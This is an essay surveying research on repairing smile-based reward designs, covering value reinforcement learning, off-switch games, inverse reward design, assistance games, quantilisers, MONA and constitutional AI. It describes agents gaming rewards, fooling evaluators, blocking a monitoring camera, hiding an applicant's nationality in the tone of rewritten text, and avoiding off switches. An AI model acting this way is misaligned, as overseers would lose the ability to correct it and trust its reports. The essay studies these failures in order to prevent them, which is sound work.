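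The result also depends on what the judge knows. The people watching the taxi could see every collision, and each one cost them money. The people booking a trip could not see the error, so an honest reply earned less approval than a lie. The robot hand fooled its evaluators until they could judge depth, and then it learned to grasp.

The comparison is confounded because most of the successes came from weak systems playing simple games, while most of the failures came from language models. Greater capability probably does make it easier to please people dishonestly. But the robot hand was also a weak system, and it found a way to fool its evaluators without understanding anything about them.

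Smiles might teach a household robot to make good tea, because the person drinking it can tell whether it is good. They would be a poor guide for what the robot tells its owner about her health or money, because she may not find out for years that it was wrong.

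## Can the proposal be repaired?

A designer who knows that smiles reliably show whether the owner likes her tea, but not whether she is healthy, could keep the smile detector and change how the robot uses it. The robot could treat smiles as evidence about what its owner values, or judge its plans by what she wants today instead of how she will react later. The designer could also limit how hard the robot searches for reward. AI companies mostly take a more drastic approach, in which a language model scores conduct against written principles.

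### Smiles as evidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent rewarded for smiles tries to maximize that reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead treats reward as evidence. It assumes that people have a true utility function, which the agent infers from the rewards it observes.

Suppose the household robot is unsure whether its owner wants her life to go well or only wants to feel good. An hour of help is worth 10 in either case. An hour on a euphoria drug is worth 0 if she wants her life to go well and 50 if she only wants to feel good. The robot gives the "feel good" hypothesis a probability of 0.1, so the drug is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. This is less than 10, so the robot helps.

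The smile that would follow the drug doesn't change this. By Bayes' rule:

odds of "feel good" after the smile = odds before × P(smile | drug, "feel good") ÷ P(smile | drug, "life goes well")

The drug makes anyone smile, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. A smile over a cup of tea is more informative, because she might not have smiled.

This works only if the robot understands what causes the smile. Suppose it assumes that a reward of 50 means the outcome is worth 50. The drug is worth 50 only under the "feel good" hypothesis, so the reward would make the robot certain of that hypothesis. The robot can predict this, so it drugs her to get the evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that learns in this way, with no further restriction, values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

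They therefore restrict the agent to actions for which the predicted probability of observing each reward matches the predicted probability that the outcome is worth that much. The robot predicts that the drug is certain to bring 50 points but has only a 10% chance of being worth 50, so the rule forbids taking it. Nobody has to list the ways of cheating in advance. In a toy world with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose to falsify its own reward reading, but under most settings the restricted agent could choose only honest states.

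This approach mainly helps with condition 3, because the robot no longer gains by producing the signal for its own sake. But the theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and the designers still have to supply suitable starting beliefs.

### When the starting beliefs are wrong

If the robot gives "feel good" a probability of 0.3, the drug is worth 15 on average, which is more than help is worth. But the robot could still ask her first whether she wants the drug. Suppose she would refuse 90% of the time if she wants her life to go well, and 10% of the time if she only wants to feel good. A refusal would then lower the probability of "feel good" from 0.3 to about 0.05, and the robot would go back to helping.

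But if the robot starts at 0.999, a refusal lowers the probability only to 0.991, and the robot drugs her anyway. Her smile afterwards can't correct the mistake, because the robot rightly ignores drugged smiles. If it starts at exactly 1, no evidence can lower the probability, and Everitt and Hutter's rule permits the drug because the two predictions agree.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that similar errors can make an AI ignore an off switch. In Carey's game, an AI that is uncertain about a person's preferences has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which makes it count a large loss as a large gain. The error matters in half of those cases, and the person then loses 50. The average loss from the error is therefore 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the person can gain at most in the game.

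If the AI decides whether to obey an off switch, the switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI is sure that carrying on is better. If the designers force it to obey, the person can expect to gain 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will, and the person can again expect a loss.

Other work on off switches also suggests that an AI's uncertainty about what people want is an unreliable basis for obedience. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI has less reason to defer to someone if it is too certain of what they want and knows they are irrational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) reports that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

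### What the designers had in mind

The reward function is also evidence of what its designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross dirt and grass. It says nothing sensible about lava because she never thought of lava. Their method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the setting they have in mind:

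P(true reward | written reward, setting) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, setting) × P(true reward)

Alice's setting contains no lava, so the reward she wrote is consistent with both a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it. The robot considers both possibilities and chooses the route that does best in the worst plausible case, so it avoids the lava. In simulations, robots using this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The improvement was smaller when the robots relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava to identify the terrain.

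For the household robot, the method mainly helps with condition 2, recognition in new cases. The robot's designers had ordinary homes in mind, where "a smile on a person" and "a smile in the image" occur together, so a cautious robot would not rely on a photograph of one. But if flattery already earned points in those homes, the robot would infer that the designers wanted flattery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava. They suggest having the robot ask the designer about such cases. The method also fails if the robot's starting beliefs include nothing close to the true reward.

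### Making the person a second player

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has to learn this from what the person does, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. The assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what the person wants and not on their approval.

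For years, researchers could solve only tiny versions of these games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in Minecraft, where the assistant helps a human build a house from blocks without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the human's next action, then used those predictions to search ahead.

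With a simulated human, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated goal by watching someone. But during training, Laidlaw and colleagues could compute the true reward by giving a point for each block that matched the plan, and nobody has such a plan for a person's life. For chatbots, the researchers suggest that another language model could judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task, but that model's judgment would itself be a proxy for the true reward.

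*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the two players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

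The guarantee requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm too, which few robot owners would do. It also assumes that the human's preferences may change but not in response to the assistant, so it does not cover the robot that spends 24 hours altering its owner.

All these methods leave condition 4 unresolved. Their theorems describe an agent that tries to satisfy unknown human preferences, but a network trained in an assistance game might learn some other goal that earns the same reward.

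### Asking people as they are now

Hibbard later proposed a two-stage design to remove the incentive to alter people. In the first stage, a system observes people without acting and learns a model of the world that includes each person. In the second, another system uses this model to choose actions. It predicts a future, shows it to the simulated people through an interactive visualisation, and asks each to rate it from 0 to 1.

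He writes the resulting utility function with three arguments:

u(hₘ, hₓ, h′)

Here hₘ is the history from which the system learned its model, h′ is the future being judged, and hₓ fixes the moment from which people judge it. Hibbard sets hₓ to the present. Suppose the robot could alter its owner so that she would rate her new life at 1.0. Her present self would rate that life at 0.1 and a future of ordinary help at 0.7. The robot chooses ordinary help because it counts only her present self's ratings.

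This removes the reward for changing people's values, which helps with condition 3. It also helps with condition 1, because an overall judgement of a future is better evidence of what someone values than a smile is. But the system would search through a vast number of futures for the ones its simulated judges rate highest. Some of these might look good only during the short period the judges explore, so the system could end up optimising how a future looks in the visualisation instead of how good it is.

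The design also needs detailed observation of everyone it models. Hibbard calls it "very intrusive" and acknowledges that no computer in this universe could calculate it exactly.

Judging the future by present values could also prevent moral progress. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run by the "human prejudices of past centuries", and concludes that the system must regularly relearn people's values. But a system that maximises utility by today's values has a reason to block the next update. Hibbard therefore makes updating a fixed part of the design rather than an action the system chooses.

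Even then, the system could influence people between updates. Each generation might approve of a small change in its values, and the changes could add up to something the first generation would have found appalling. Human culture changes this way too, so the difficulty is distinguishing moral progress from gradual manipulation, which Hibbard's formula doesn't do.

### Searching less hard

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem on hackable rewards that designers must limit either the policies available to an agent or how strongly it optimises. A quantiliser limits optimisation. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a careful person might do, ranks those actions by the proxy, and picks at random from a top fraction of them. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). Demski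 and Garrabrant compare it to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the choice is probably safe.

The railway example from Cross and colleagues shows how much the fraction matters. As before, the crash has a starting probability of 0.01 and the other three outcomes have 0.33 each. The agent ranks the crash first and sending both trains straight second, so the top 10% of the starting probability consists of the crash (0.01) and part of "both straight" (0.09). The expected human value is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

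| The agent picks at random from | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 1% | 0.66 |
| The top 34% | 2.9% | 0.87 |
| The top 10% | 10% | 0.81 |
| The top 1% | 100% | 0 |

A quantiliser that uses the top fraction q can make an outcome at most 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution. With the top 10%, the crash becomes ten times as likely. That is acceptable if a crash is worth 0, but if it is worth −50, the expected value falls from 0.16 with no optimisation to −4.19. The designer therefore needs to know how bad the rare outcomes are and how often trusted behaviour produces them.

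For the household robot, the trusted distribution might be what human carers do. Carers almost never tape photographs over cameras, so a quantiliser would almost never do so either. But suppose carers spend a tenth of their hours flattering people. Flattery gets more smiles than help does, so a robot that picked from the top 10% of carers' actions, ranked by smiles, would flatter all the time, and its average utility would be 4, compared with the carers' 9.4. Quantilisers help with condition 3 when the failures are rare, but they can make a common violation of condition 1 worse.

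The limit also weakens when the robot makes many separate choices. If taping up the photograph takes two steps, each with a 1% chance under trusted behaviour, a carer would do both once in 10,000 tries. A robot that picked from the top 10% at each step could do both as often as once in 100. Applying the limit to whole plans would avoid this, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution of such plans. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such distributions would come from.

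A penalty for straying from a trusted policy works similarly. The agent maximises:

expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the trusted policy

The best policy under this rule is the Boltzmann formula from the railway example, with k equal to 1/λ. The expected human value is 0.81 when λ = 0.1 and 0.16 when λ = 0.02. Unlike a quantiliser, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an outcome can become, and it can be outweighed by an enormous error in the reward.

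Designers may also be unwilling to accept weaker performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects a general limit on optimisation because it would restrict an agent's planning everywhere. It instead suggests limiting how far ahead the agent plans.

### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to care only about its current step. An overseer adds a reward for how useful that step seems for the future, so the agent can still work towards distant goals. For each step, the agent maximises:

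immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the step

Rewards from later steps don't count in training. Taping up the photograph takes five minutes and earns points only afterwards, so the robot gets no credit for those points, and an overseer would hardly approve of it reaching for the tape. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

The MONA paper tested this in a grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. The agent could score twice if it first pushed a box in front of the camera. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

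In another test, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

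The overseer has to judge each step without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after another model completed the task, the hidden signals returned. Their method therefore relies on what Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement" instead of the grounded rewards that were supposed to replace it. It also loses good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled experts until they understood that it was brilliant.

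MONA helps with condition 3 only when cheating takes several steps. A robot can make its owner smile in one step with a compliment, so it would still flatter them unless the overseer noticed and disapproved.

### Scoring conduct against written principles

A language model could recognise flattery and give it a low score. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, one model writes two answers and another chooses the one that better follows a written principle. These choices train a reward model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) similarly uses a language model to provide rewards, so that people can specify their objectives more easily.

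In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a constitution with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Their largest models learned to be harmless in conversation and expressed no interest in power or self-preservation, though more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's and were tested on what they said, not on what they did as agents.

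Current documents are longer but also rely heavily on general principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops many detailed rules about style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a few absolute limits but mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to act in certain ways. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to help create its own training data, including rankings of possible answers.

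Hibbard thought written rules were probably hopeless because they are ambiguous and people are bad at describing their own values. He cites an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many happily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard wanted machines to learn values statistically, as translation programs had learned languages from huge collections of text instead of linguists' rules. His objection applies less to language models, because they interpret a short principle using what they have learned from a large amount of human writing.

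A model of this kind can help with condition 1 because it can distinguish a pleasant hour from a useful one, and with condition 2 because it can tell a photograph from a person. But condition 3 remains a problem because training a system to raise its scores can teach it conduct that only seems principled. For example, a robot could describe its day selectively or learn which moral phrases score well.

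Condition 4 also remains a problem, since Højmark and colleagues found signs that some models adjust their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, which might help if the models accept the reasons rather than just learn to repeat them. Scoring a model's reasoning as well as its behaviour would bring its reward closer to Byrnes's social rewards, but there is the same risk that the model learns to satisfy the scorer.

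### Is it still the same proposal?

Using written principles keeps part of Hibbard's design. A trained recogniser still scores what has happened, and another system still learns to increase that score. Hibbard's recogniser was not simple internally either, because it had to learn from examples.

But Hibbard expected considerate conduct to come from the reward, whereas a language model learns what people mean by honesty, cruelty and consent from human writing, before anyone rewards it for good conduct. The principle "Do what's best for humanity" can be this short only because the model already understands it. An untrained network couldn't use this principle, although it could learn to increase a smile counter.

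Scoring conduct against principles therefore means giving up the idea that a simple sensory reward can supply the values. This approach is closer to Legg's suggestion that machines could learn about morality from what people say to one another. Smiles could still be useful evidence, because the robot could not learn from reading whether its owner liked this morning's tea.
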